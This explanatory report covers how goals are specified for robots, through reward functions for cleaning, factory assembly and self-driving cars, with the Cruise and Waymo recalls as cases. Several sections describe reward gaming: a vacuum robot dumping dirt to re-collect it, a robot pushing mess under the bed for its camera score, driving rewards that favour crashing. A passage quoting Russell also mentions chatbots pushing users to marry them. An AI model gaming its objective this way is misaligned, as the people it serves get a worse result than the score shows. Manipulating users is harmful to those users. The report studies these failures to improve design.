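# Specifying goals for robots: why cleaning a house is harder to specify than driving or factory work

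## What does it mean to give a robot a goal?

In robotics and artificial intelligence, goal specification means stating what a robot should achieve in a form that the robot can pursue and other people can check. Someone has to settle what the job is before asking whether a robot can do it. On a production line, that may take one sentence, for instance that every part of type A ends up in bin A. A self-driving car's goal takes much more to specify, since passengers want to arrive unhurt and without feeling sick. A person who tells a household robot to "clean the house" leaves open which things are rubbish, which things must stay where they are, and when the robot should stop.

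### Ways of telling a robot what to do

The most direct way to give a robot a goal is to script its motions. An engineer writes down each movement, or a set of "if this, do that" rules, and the robot follows them. Russell and Norvig (1995), in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, observe that such a machine can perform well without containing the measure people use to judge it. The goal stays in the engineer's head, and the script works as long as the world matches the engineer's assumptions. Their example of a mismatch is the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

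A goal condition is a statement about the end state that is either true or false, such as "every plate is in the cupboard". The engineer no longer chooses the movements. Instead, a planning program searches for a sequence of actions, usually the most efficient one, that makes the statement true. The drawback is that a goal condition doesn't distinguish between better and worse failures. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) discusses a small grid with a goal square and a square on fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, walking into the fire counts as no worse a failure than standing still at the start.

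A reward function can express that distinction. It gives the robot a number for each step or outcome, and training adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the total. Open Source For You's *Using Reinforcement Learning to Run a Cleaner Bot* (2026), a programming tutorial, gives a cleaning robot 10 points for cleaning and subtracts 50 for a dead battery.

People can also show the robot what they want. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* describes Gemini, a two-armed robot in Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. Gemini watched a person lay a fork to the left of a plate. One demonstration fits at least two rules: forks go to the left of plates, or forks go on that spot on the table. Gemini's learning algorithms needed a few demonstrations to find the right rule.

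The remaining option is to state the goal in ordinary speech. In the Mindscape podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell, the textbook's co-author, gives the example "Take me to the airport". The passenger does not mean "at all costs". If an earthquake has brought down the bridge, nobody wants a 200-mile detour that ends an hour after the flight has left, and a human driver knows this without being told. The instruction is underspecified because several outcomes satisfy it but only some are acceptable. Something inside the robot must also turn the words into movements, so using speech moves the problem of stating the goal elsewhere but does not solve it.

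### Rewards put behaviours in order

Reward functions deserve a closer look, because they make visible in numbers what any stated goal does. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the vocabulary. A policy is the rule that chooses the robot's actions; formally, it assigns a probability to each action in each state of the world. Running the policy once from start to finish produces a trajectory, the record of states and actions τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T). The reward function R assigns a number to each step of that record, and the return is the sum of those numbers:

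G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t from 1 to T − 1

Chance plays a part in most surroundings, so the same policy can produce a good trajectory on Monday and a poor one on Tuesday. The score of a policy π is therefore its average return, J(π) = E[G(τ)]. (Many systems also discount, which means that they count later rewards for less than earlier ones.)

These scores rank policies for training. If J(A) is greater than J(B), policy A counts as better, even if people would prefer B. The tutorial's cleaning robot earns 10 for each cleaning and loses 50 if its battery runs flat. A policy that cleans three times and then drives back to charge would have a return of 30. One that cleans nine times and then runs flat in the middle of the lobby would have a return of 90 − 50 = 40, so it ranks higher. Whoever chose the two numbers also decided, perhaps without noticing, that five cleanings make up for one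 dead battery.

Suppose the building's manager would rather have three cleanings and a working robot. The goal is then misspecified, because it ranks some outcomes differently from the people it is meant to serve. A better learning algorithm would not help, because it would be more likely to find the nine-cleaning policy and stick to it. Knox and colleagues write that a perfect optimiser is "only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing".

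Abel and colleagues studied whether a designer with enough patience could always find the right numbers. In their setup, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and then writes a reward function to convey it to a learning robot, Bob. Her task might be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories. They proved that each of these kinds includes some tasks that no Markov reward function can express, meaning one that depends only on the present step and not on what happened earlier.

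*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the simple example of the goal "always go in the same direction". If always going north and always going east are both best policies, then north and east must both be best actions in every square. A policy that zigzags between them is then also a best policy, even though the designer wanted to rule it out. Letting the robot remember its first move, and counting that memory as part of the state, would avoid this problem.

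For household work, the bigger problem is probably Alice's first step. Abel and colleagues provide algorithms that construct a suitable reward function where one exists, but Alice must first supply her set or ordering. The paper also cites an earlier remark by co-author Michael Littman and others that it is hard to choose a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Most people have never had to weigh one against the other numerically.

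### The vacuum cleaner that makes its own dirt

A well-known example of a wrong ranking comes from Russell and Norvig. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a robot in a world of two squares, A and B, either of which may be dirty. The robot can tell which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. It is programmed to suck up the dirt if there is any, and otherwise to move to the other square.

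One plausible way to score a cleaning robot is by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. But a robot can maximise this amount by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor and cleaning it up again, throughout the shift. The chapter instead awards one point for each clean square at each time step. To see how this reverses the ranking, suppose each square starts with one unit of dirt, a run lasts 1,000 steps, and a robot can dump one unit in a single step.

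| Behaviour | Score for dirt collected | Score for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans both squares, then stops | 2 | 1,998 |
| Cleans both squares, then dumps and re-collects one unit until time runs out | 500 | 1,499 |

The dumping robot wins by 250 to one under the first measure but loses under the second, because each dump leaves one fewer clean square. Its hardware and learning ability are the same in both columns.

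Russell and Norvig conclude from this that designers should base the measure on what they want in the environment, not on how they think the robot should behave. For a cleaning robot, that means measuring how clean the floor is rather than how much dirt the robot collects. The amount of dirt collected is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. In the 1995 edition, where the robot cheats by carrying in fresh dirt each morning, Russell and Norvig acknowledge that cleanness is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. Designers often use the proxy because they have a sensor for it.

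Even a short performance measure can differ between its written description and its code. In *The Vacuum World*, a program for simulating this kind of robot on a larger grid, the description says the robot earns 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, but the formula beneath it counts only the dirt inside the robot at the time of scoring. A robot that dumped its dirt and vacuumed it up again would therefore gain points under the description but not under the formula. The formula also subtracts one point per step and 1,000 points if the robot fails to return home, which cancels the points for ten pieces of dirt.

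The clean-floor measure is better than the dirt measure but still incomplete. According to the textbook, it leaves out noise and electricity use. It also gives the same score to a robot that does a mediocre job all day and one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks, if the average cleanliness is the same. Once both squares are clean, the three-line program above moves back and forth between them forever. This doesn't lower its score under the clean-floor measure, but the program would score badly if the designer added a penalty for each move.

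### The standard model and Russell's objection to it

In all these examples, people supply the objective and the machine works out how to reach it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model of artificial intelligence. It covers both a planner with a goal condition and a cost for each action, and a learning system with a reward function. He finds the same pattern in control engineering, where engineers minimise a cost function, and in economics, where economists maximise welfare.

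In the Mindscape interview, Russell calls the model an engineering mistake, despite its successes, because it relies on people stating perfectly what they want. His argument starts from the difference between artificial tasks and real ones. The fourth edition of the textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that chess comes with its objective built in, unlike driving. A strict goal of safety would keep the car in the garage, so somebody has to decide how much risk a quicker journey is worth and how much braking a passenger should put up with. In a laboratory, a designer who gets this wrong can reset the system, correct the objective and try again. Outside the laboratory, the machine's mistakes have consequences, and a more capable machine pursues the wrong objective more effectively.

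He proposes that the machine start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour, which he formalises as an assistance game. But he grants that the standard model remains valid as a special case, where people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly "within the machine's scope of action". An objective therefore only has to be right about the things the machine can affect. In one version of the textbook's two-square world, the robot can only move left, move right or suck up dirt. It cannot dump dirt, so even the bad measure would do no damage.

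Russell has since added a second worry, about large language models. In *AI* (Russell 2024), a talk to safety researchers, he says that these models do not optimise a fixed objective, because their makers train them to imitate people. He expects machines that imitate goal-driven people to acquire human goals themselves, and mentions chatbots that try to persuade users to marry them. This argument is weaker than the one about fixed objectives, because it rests on an inference from the training method and an anecdote. In his view, though, removing the explicit reward function would not solve the problem.

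### A wrong goal or a weak robot

A robot may do something unwelcome because it was given the wrong goal, which it may have pursued very well, or because it was given the right goal and could not reach it. The first is a failure of specification and the second is a failure of capability. When the host suggests in the interview that the danger comes from stupid algorithms, Russell insists that the algorithm does its work properly and "we are specifying its work incorrectly".

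One way to test a robot's goal is to imagine that the robot achieved the best possible score on it, and ask whether the people concerned would be content. A vacuum cleaner that leaves dust under the sofa because it is too tall to fit has failed in capability, assuming its goal covered the whole floor. But a robot that scores points for a room that looks tidy to its camera can get the top score by pushing everything under the bed, which is how Russell says he tidied his own room as a child. The room is still a mess, and a stronger arm wouldn't fix that because the fault is in the goal.

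Sensors make it harder to tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability. If an inspector scores the floor and the robot misses a stain that its camera cannot see, the robot lacks the ability to find the stain. Russell and Norvig say that one cannot blame an agent for ignoring what it could not perceive. But if the robot's own camera supplies the score, the stated goal is wrong because it has become "no stains visible to the camera".

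The two failures can also hide each other. A weak robot may never find the loophole in a bad goal, so the goal looks sound until someone improves the robot. Knox and colleagues report from their own experience that designers commonly evaluate a reward function by training a policy on it and judging the resulting behaviour by eye. This makes the two failures hard to tell apart, because poor behaviour may come from the reward or the training, and decent behaviour is weak evidence that either is sound.

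### Five questions for comparing tasks

Russell and Norvig's textbook lists properties that affect how difficult an environment is for a robot, such as whether the robot can see everything relevant, whether other agents are present, and whether things change while it deliberates. These properties mostly concern how hard it is to act well. To compare a factory station, a road and a home, we also need to assess how hard it is to specify what acting well means. The five questions below were written for this report for that purpose and do not come from the textbook.

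1. Is the list of outcomes that matter short and closed? For a part-picking robot the textbook needs a single measure, the percentage of parts in the correct bins. For a taxi it lists safety, speed, legality, comfort and profit, and remarks that some of these conflict.
2. Can sensors tell whether the robot achieved those outcomes? Where they cannot, designers fall back on a proxy.
3. Is there one agreed standard from outside, such as a drawing with tolerances or a law? Without one, the robot's builder has to choose between the tastes of different people.
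4. Does the goal stay the same between sites and days? If it does, the effort of stating it carefully pays off many times over.
5. Can people arrange the surroundings so that what they left unsaid does not matter?

A "yes" to the last question can make up for a "no" to several of the others. The textbook's inspection robot works at a conveyor belt where the lighting is always the same and only familiar kinds of part arrive, and all it can do is accept or reject each part. Its designer doesn't have to specify how it should behave around pets, because it won't encounter any.

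## Why can a factory task be specified almost completely?

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, September 2026) reports that factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and installed more than 600,000 that year. The federation uses the official definition of an industrial robot, a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three axes of movement. Because the arm is multipurpose, it arrives without a task. Its task comes from the work cell, the station that engineers build around it from fixtures, sensors and fences.

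### What the engineer writes down

The specification for a factory station is a short list. It includes the part, the fixture that holds the part in a known place, and the pose (position and orientation) in which the part must end up. It also includes a tolerance for errors in that pose, a force limit if parts press against each other, a cycle time, and the sensor or gauge used to check whether the result passes.

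For example, Figure AI's humanoid robot Figure 02 loaded sheet metal for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. The robot took parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, and conventional robots then welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the task's requirements.

| Item | Loading station at Spartanburg |
|---|---|
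| Parts | Three pieces of sheet metal per cycle |
| Fixture | A welding fixture behind a door that opens for loading |
| Tolerance | 5 mm |
| Cycle time | 84 seconds in total, 37 of them for loading |
| Pass | All three parts correctly loaded, in more than 99% of cycles per shift |
| Human help | No pauses or resets by a person during a shift |

The task can be specified without telling the robot what a car is. A ten-hour shift fits about 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so the placement target allows roughly four bad loads per shift, which an inspector could count.

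BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) reports that over ten months the robot moved more than 90,000 components in about 1,250 operating hours and helped produce more than 30,000 cars. Figure gives the same totals but puts the deployment at eleven months. The last two rows of the table are targets, and Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) notes that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met them. We can't work out the cycle time from the published totals either. At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds of running time, but the robot may have spent much of that time waiting for the line, so the average doesn't prove that it was slow.

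A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was doing one limited chore in the company's pilot with Figure, and that until March 2025 it had practised only outside production hours. The pilot is good evidence that BMW and Figure could state the job precisely, but weaker evidence of how well the robot did it.

### The factory changes to fit the robot

The list can be short because the plant is set up to handle much of what it omits. For instance, the list doesn't include a rule against dropping sheet metal on someone's foot, because barriers keep people away. BMW says the Spartanburg pilot led to revised safety concepts with additional barriers and partitions, and to better 5G coverage in the hall. The company also chose the body shop because it was already highly automated and transport robots brought almost all the material to the line.

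Researchers also change their laboratory hardware so that they have less to specify. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained a robot arm at NVIDIA on four assembly tasks. They gave it fingers that cannot drop the peg, so the reward needs no penalty for dropping it. For a task with a computer memory module, they altered the clips beside the slot so that the robot could pull the module out again by itself.

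### A reward for putting a peg in a hole

With the surroundings under control, an engineer can write a reward function that puts outcomes in the right order. Suppose a robot must push a peg 20 mm into a hole. It has 30 seconds, and the attempt ends early only if the peg reaches full depth. Using illustrative numbers, the return for one attempt is

G = 100D − t − 200F

Here D is 1 if the peg reaches 20 mm and 0 otherwise, t is the time in seconds, and F is 1 if the contact force ever exceeds 15 newtons and 0 otherwise.

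| Attempt | Time | Peak force | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted gently and quickly | 5 s | 6 N | 95 |
| Inserted gently but slowly | 12 s | 6 N | 88 |
| Not inserted, nothing damaged | 30 s | 6 N | −30 |
| Forced in | 3 s | 40 N | −103 |
| Forced and jammed | 30 s | 40 N | −230 |

An engineer who treats an overloaded part as scrap would rank the five attempts the same way. The exact penalty hardly matters for this ranking. Gentle attempts always score at least −30 and forced ones at most −100, and any penalty over 130 would keep every forced attempt below every gentle one.

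The exact penalty does matter when outcomes depend on chance, because training compares average returns. A careful policy that always takes 12 seconds averages 88. A hasty policy that takes 3 seconds but breaks the force limit in a fraction p of its attempts averages 97 − 200p, which is higher if p is below 4.5%. The engineer may not want to scrap four parts in a hundred to save nine seconds on each. But a factory knows what a part and a second of station time cost. If a scrapped part costs as much as 2,000 seconds, the penalty should be 2,000, and the hasty policy then has the higher average only if it ruins fewer than 0.45% of the parts.

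Researchers often reward a robot for more than the outcome, because a robot that has never inserted a peg gets little guidance from a bonus for inserting one. Adding rewards for behaviour thought to help is called reward shaping. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines success as reaching a prescribed depth with the peg aligned, but during training it also rewards the robot for bringing the peg closer to its target sideways position, rotation and depth. Moving down earns nothing until the peg's rotation is nearly right, and then earns more as the peg lines up with the hole, so the robot gains little by pressing the peg against the rim.

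In simulation, the success rate with this reward reached 98.2%. With an earlier kind of reward that did not separate alignment from insertion, the rate stayed near zero when the researchers trained directly for full depth, but reached 96.5% when they started with a shallower target. The desired end state was the same each time, so the difficulty was in training the robot to reach it.

The researchers' reward discourages large and abrupt movements, but it contains no force limit and no penalty for time taken. The robot can also sense the forces at its fingertips. When the researchers gave a real robot a hole position that was off by up to 3 mm, this sense of touch raised the success rate from 69% to 84% and lowered the average peak force from 3.08 to 2.65 newtons.

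### When the reward is only pass or fail

Johannsmeier and Narang did not use the extra guidance. Their robot receives a reward of 1 when a trained network's estimated probability that the part is in place is high enough, and 0 otherwise. A robot can get a high score from such a network without completing the task, which matters more for household tasks. For each task, an operator first recorded 20 demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand, which took two and a half to three minutes, and then corrected the robot while it practised.

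In 100 test runs per task, the trained robot succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, and successful runs took about two to four seconds on average. Two of the tasks came from a real electronics production process. The results are limited because the robot already held the part at the start, one operator did all the teaching, and only the memory-module task had several training runs.

Pass-or-fail checks also let engineers divide a longer job into steps and see which step needs work. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) splits an installation into picking up a component by suction, starting to insert it and seating it fully. The paper reports that a robot trained with the complete method passed all three checks in each of 100 unaided runs. Without human corrections during training, the robot still managed every insertion it began,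 but seated only 81% of the components.

A check can still leave something out. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a memory module counts as inserted once it is fully seated, whether or not the retaining clips have engaged. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a manufacturer that ships computers would presumably want the clips closed. It could add that condition to the list without changing the others.

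A task can be hard even when success is easy to check. *From Reach to Insert* (2026) describes robots that put pegs into holes of five shapes. With 1.5 mm of clearance, the methods that used reinforcement learning succeeded nearly every time. At 0.05 mm, the best of them succeeded 67% of the time, after 4,000 recorded steps of practice. The goal was equally clear at both clearances, so the success rate fell because the robots were less able to do the task.

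### Worker safety stays outside the reward

None of these rewards has a term for people. Factories handle worker safety separately, through standards such as ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025. One part covers robot makers, and the other covers those who build robots into complete cells. The BMW Group also says it was essential to involve its occupational safety staff, among others, early in the first tests with Figure 02.

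The peg formula shows why this separation makes sense. Suppose the engineer added a penalty of 10,000 points for injuring someone. Since each second loses the robot one point, saving one second would be worth as much as avoiding a 1-in-10,000 chance of an injury. With a larger penalty, the robot could still trade some risk of injury for time, but at a different rate. A gate that stops the robot whenever somebody opens it prevents this trade, because the robot cannot improve its score by continuing.

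Leaving a safety limit to the learned policy would also be risky because the policy may react too late. Johannsmeier and Narang had a robot arm press on a hard surface until the force exceeded 10 newtons, and checked the force ten times a second, as often as their policy acts. The force peaked at 22.5 newtons with their own controller and at 46.5 newtons with a simpler controller of a common type. They offer no guarantee for the worst case.

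### Where the specification weakens

BMW's next task for Figure's robots is less orderly. *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* describes parts that arrive unsorted in large containers, which the newer Figure 03 must sort into a trolley. According to Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW*, the parts may have shifted or turned, or may be partly hidden, so no fixed series of movements will work. The goal is still clear, because each part has a correct slot.

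A task is harder to specify in a warehouse that stocks items its robot has never handled than in a factory. "Put the ordered item in the box" leaves out how to grip each item, and a grip that suits a tin of paint would crush a bag of crisps. A barcode scan can confirm that the robot picked the right item, but not that the item is undamaged. The operator can keep the specification short by restricting the robot to sturdy goods, but the robot then handles fewer of the warehouse's items.

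When products change often, the wording of the goal barely changes from one connector to the next, but the fixtures, gauges and trained policies may all need replacing. *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) trained a separate policy for each of 100 assemblies and reached an average success rate of about 80%. Ma and colleagues' policies succeeded 92% of the time in simulation when only the clearance changed, but 71% when the shape of the hole changed. The checks also take time to change. Adjusting fixed measuring stations after a model change took several hours to several days, according to an Assembly Magazine article from the years when Spartanburg built the Z3. A factory that makes small batches spreads that work over fewer parts.

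People who share a robot's space have preferences that no engineering drawing specifies. Camillo, in *Human-Robot Collaboration Quickens BIW Completion*, describes a robot at BMW's Munich plant that hands pieces of metal to a worker, who places them in machines. A safety standard can limit how fast and how forcefully such a robot moves, but it cannot specify when this worker would like the next piece or whether a colleague on the late shift would prefer to wait.

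Factories can also choose a bad measure. Suppose a manager scores the Spartanburg station only by loads per hour. A robot that takes 84 seconds per load completes about 43 an hour. A robot that skips the final alignment and takes 60 seconds completes 60, so it scores higher even if six of those loads are wrong. Figure's requirements prevent this by setting a placement target as well as a cycle time. Research results require the same caution. For example, Johannsmeier and Narang average their cycle times over successful runs only, so the times mean little without the success rates printed beside them.

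### The five questions, answered for the factory

At a fixed factory station, only a short list of outcomes matters, and the next step in production depends on nothing outside that list. Sensors and gauges can check most of these outcomes, although someone has to remember to list details such as the retaining clips. If two engineers disagree about whether a part is in place, they can measure it against the agreed drawing. The goal changes only when the product does, so a careful specification can be used thousands of times.

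People can arrange the surroundings in a factory, and this answer to the fifth question supports the other four. If containers are unsorted or a worker is within reach, the factory has less of this control and must specify more. A company cannot rebuild its customers' homes in this way. Market Business News reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. A carmaker also cannot fence every road its cars will use.

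## Is the goal of driving as easy to specify as it looks?

A self-driving car works on roads its maker does not control, but its job still sounds simple. The car should take the passenger to an address without hitting anything or breaking the law. The address is a point on a map, so the car can check whether it has arrived. Few other outcomes matter, and most passengers would name the same ones, such as a short journey and a smooth ride.

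Lawmakers and road builders have also specified much of the driving task already. Traffic law sets speed limits and right of way at junctions, and road builders have marked out where cars may drive. A manufacturer can narrow the task further by declaring an operating domain, the conditions in which its system may drive. A company that parks its cars when it snows, for example, doesn't have to specify how they should drive in snow. UN rules adopted in June 2026 require the manufacturer to define this domain in terms such as road type, speed, weather and geographic zone, and allow the system to run only inside it, according to All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*.

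Crash statistics provide an external measure of driving. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports the robotaxi company Waymo's claim that its cars have 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. These are the company's own comparisons, but police and regulators can also count crashes.

With so much settled in advance, one might expect researchers to have had little trouble writing a reward function for driving.

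### Rewards that ranked a crash above a parked car

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers, published between 2017 and 2020, on cars that learned to drive by reinforcement learning. They chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and the settings that went with it, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

The simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone involved would prefer the parked car. Both returns could be estimated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

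In a 2019 paper by Jianyu Chen and colleagues, the car lost 10 points for a collision but gained about 5 points for every tenth of a second it drove at 5 metres per second. A fifth of a second of ordinary driving therefore made up for a collision. In a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues, the car lost 50 points for either a collision or running out of time, so staying parked until time ran out was penalised as heavily as crashing.

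Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping, which gives extra reward for behaviour thought to help. Some rewarded the car for passing other vehicles or penalised it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes makes sense on an empty road, but it also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. In one case, the researchers themselves noticed that their car, in a racing game, did not take the best line round the track, partly because the reward favoured staying in the middle.

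All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error. They trained a car, watched it drive, changed the numbers and trained it again until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues object that this method fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one set of test conditions, and that the reward's effects elsewhere remain unknown. The method also changes the problem statement to suit a particular solution.

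### How many kilometres is a crash worth?

A reward function can score a crash lower than staying parked and still reward driving that leads to far too many crashes. To find out how many, suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses C points if it crashes, and earns nothing while parked. The returns for a 10 km trip are as follows:

| Outcome | Return if C = 4 | Return if C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
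| Arrives | 10 | 10 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | 1 | −95 |

When C = 4, the car gets a higher return by crashing than by staying parked. Raising C to 100 corrects that order, but most real choices involve a risk of crashing rather than a certain crash. Knox and colleagues therefore look for the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average return.

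Let L be the length of a trip, and suppose the car completes n trips for every trip that ends in a crash halfway. Driving is exactly as good as staying parked when the points add up to zero:

nL + L/2 − C = 0

The distance driven per crash is nL + L/2, and driving scores the same as staying parked when this distance equals C. The break-even rate is therefore one crash per C kilometres, whatever the trip length. If C is smaller than L/2, driving scores higher than staying parked even when every trip ends in a crash, as in the middle column. In the 10 km example with C = 100, the car breaks even when it completes 9.5 trips, or 95 km, for each crash 5 km into a trip.

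If a car gains 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per crash, driving scores better than staying parked whenever the car averages more than 100 km per crash, even though the penalty sounds severe. A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can average 500,000 km per crash must set the penalty at 500,000 points.

Knox and colleagues calculated indifference points for the nine reward functions and found that none required safer driving than they would expect from a drunk 16–17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest of the nine would have scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. That gap is far too large to be explained by the roughness of the teenager's estimated crash rate, which multiplies the age group's risk by 37 to allow for alcohol, or by the inclusion of a reward for the racing game, where real-world safety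 doesn't apply.

One of the two rewards that had passed the simpler test, for crossing a junction with a blocked view, looks reasonable but can favor driving that often ends in a crash. The car gained 1 point for getting across, lost 10 for a collision, and lost 0.01 for every fifth of a second, so it lost 3 points by waiting the full 60 seconds. If crossing takes hardly any time and the car crashes in fewer than 4 out of 11 attempts, trying to cross has a better average return than waiting.

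One reason for such low penalties is that a car crashes constantly when it has barely begun to learn, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but treat it as a training problem, because the reward that defines the task should not depend on how well the car currently drives. Researchers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

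These findings are old and come from academic research, much of it in simulators, so they don't show how commercial robotaxis were trained. But the problems persisted. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that many driving rewards still subtracted a flat amount for any collision, so a slow scrape was penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Several left out comfort. Others penalised hard braking, which could discourage a car from braking when it needs to.

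The review also describes better designs. Some make the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed at impact. Others also penalize near misses by subtracting points when the time to collision falls below a threshold. This is the time left before two vehicles would meet if neither changed course. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a crash penalty that depends on severity with a continuous measure of risk. This would fix the problem with the flat penalty, but the risk measure is still a proxy, and a car could keep its score high by never entering a busy roundabout. The review found no standard that defines safety in a form a designer could put into a reward function. The rules regulators adopted in 2026 set performance requirements for the finished vehicle and rely on a comparison with human drivers instead of a formula.

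### Outcomes that do not share a unit

The crash penalty is only one of the numbers a designer has to choose. Knox and colleagues list eight attributes of a good drive: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on the world outside. Most people would accept that list, but it is harder to measure each attribute and decide how much of one to give up for another.

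Even progress is hard to measure. If it is defined as the fraction of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would rather use the second service for their own commutes, and few people would disagree. The value of a partial trip depends on why the passenger is travelling, which the address alone doesn't determine, since one person may go to a pharmacy for a snack and another for urgent medicine.

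Obeying the law is hard to reduce to a single measure even though each offence has a penalty, because the penalties include fines, hours in court and sometimes time in prison, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against each other. Passenger experience is even harder to specify. A driver who brakes late but safely can frighten a passenger who doesn't know whether the driver has seen the obstacle. This fear wouldn't appear in the collision record, and a survey after every ride would be a nuisance.

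One proposal is to convert everything into money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for deaths, and in 2020 it valued the prevention of one expected death at $11.6 million. If a kilometre of travel is worth a dollar and deaths are the only cost, the indifference calculation puts the break-even point at one death per 11.6 million km. People can at least argue openly about this number, unlike a weight that a researcher reached by trial and error. But the number doesn't settle whether a car that merely breaks even is safe enough to allow on the road.

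Engineers can also have a program learn the weights from human driving or infer them through inverse reward design, which treats the reward the designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to check the resulting weights without already knowing the right ones.

Official driving metrics avoid the weighting problem by omitting most of the list. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, which occurs when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Companies must also report each collision, and people sometimes use these reports to calculate miles per collision. Each figure covers only distance and one kind of unwanted event. The two figures can also move in opposite directions. A nervous safety driver who takes over often will lower the miles per disengagement and may raise the miles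 per collision.

### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

A company can avoid some of the weighting by giving the car rules for particular situations. Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, had a rule for what its cars should do after a collision. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over. It stopped, then about a twentieth of a second later started moving again to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

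Cruise described the rule in a recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, titled *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). After a collision, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In San Francisco, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over.

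That was a perception error, and there were others. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The software had tracked the woman before the other car hit her, then lost track of her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Cruise says its updated collision detection would have kept the car still.

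The rule was also flawed because it let the car act on its first classification without checking it. Pulling over by mistake could drag someone, which is far worse than blocking a lane by mistakenly staying put. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Waiting for their confirmation would have avoided the dragging entirely, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

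Engineers call the manoeuvre's goal a "minimal risk condition", and that name may have hidden the problem. Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the stop with the lowest risk. Stopping at the kerb is usually a good proxy for safety after a collision, but it wasn't in this case because a person was under the car.

Crash statistics could hardly have exposed this rule in advance. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation after Cruise had ceased operations, covers 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, only five of which involved a collision with a pedestrian.

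### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars had two sensible rules about buses. They should stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and they should avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how the second rule overrode the first. While a car was stopped for a school bus, its software could determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive past the bus to clear the path, even though the bus's lights were still flashing.

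Both rules had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. It appeared only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new method led the software to classify the car as obstructing a priority vehicle during these stops.

The prediction may have been wrong, but correcting it would not have been enough, because even a car that is blocking a school bus should stay where it is while children may be crossing. The change in prediction exposed a fault in the order of priority between the rules. Waymo changed that order so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes precedence over remaining stopped for the bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo had updated by 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

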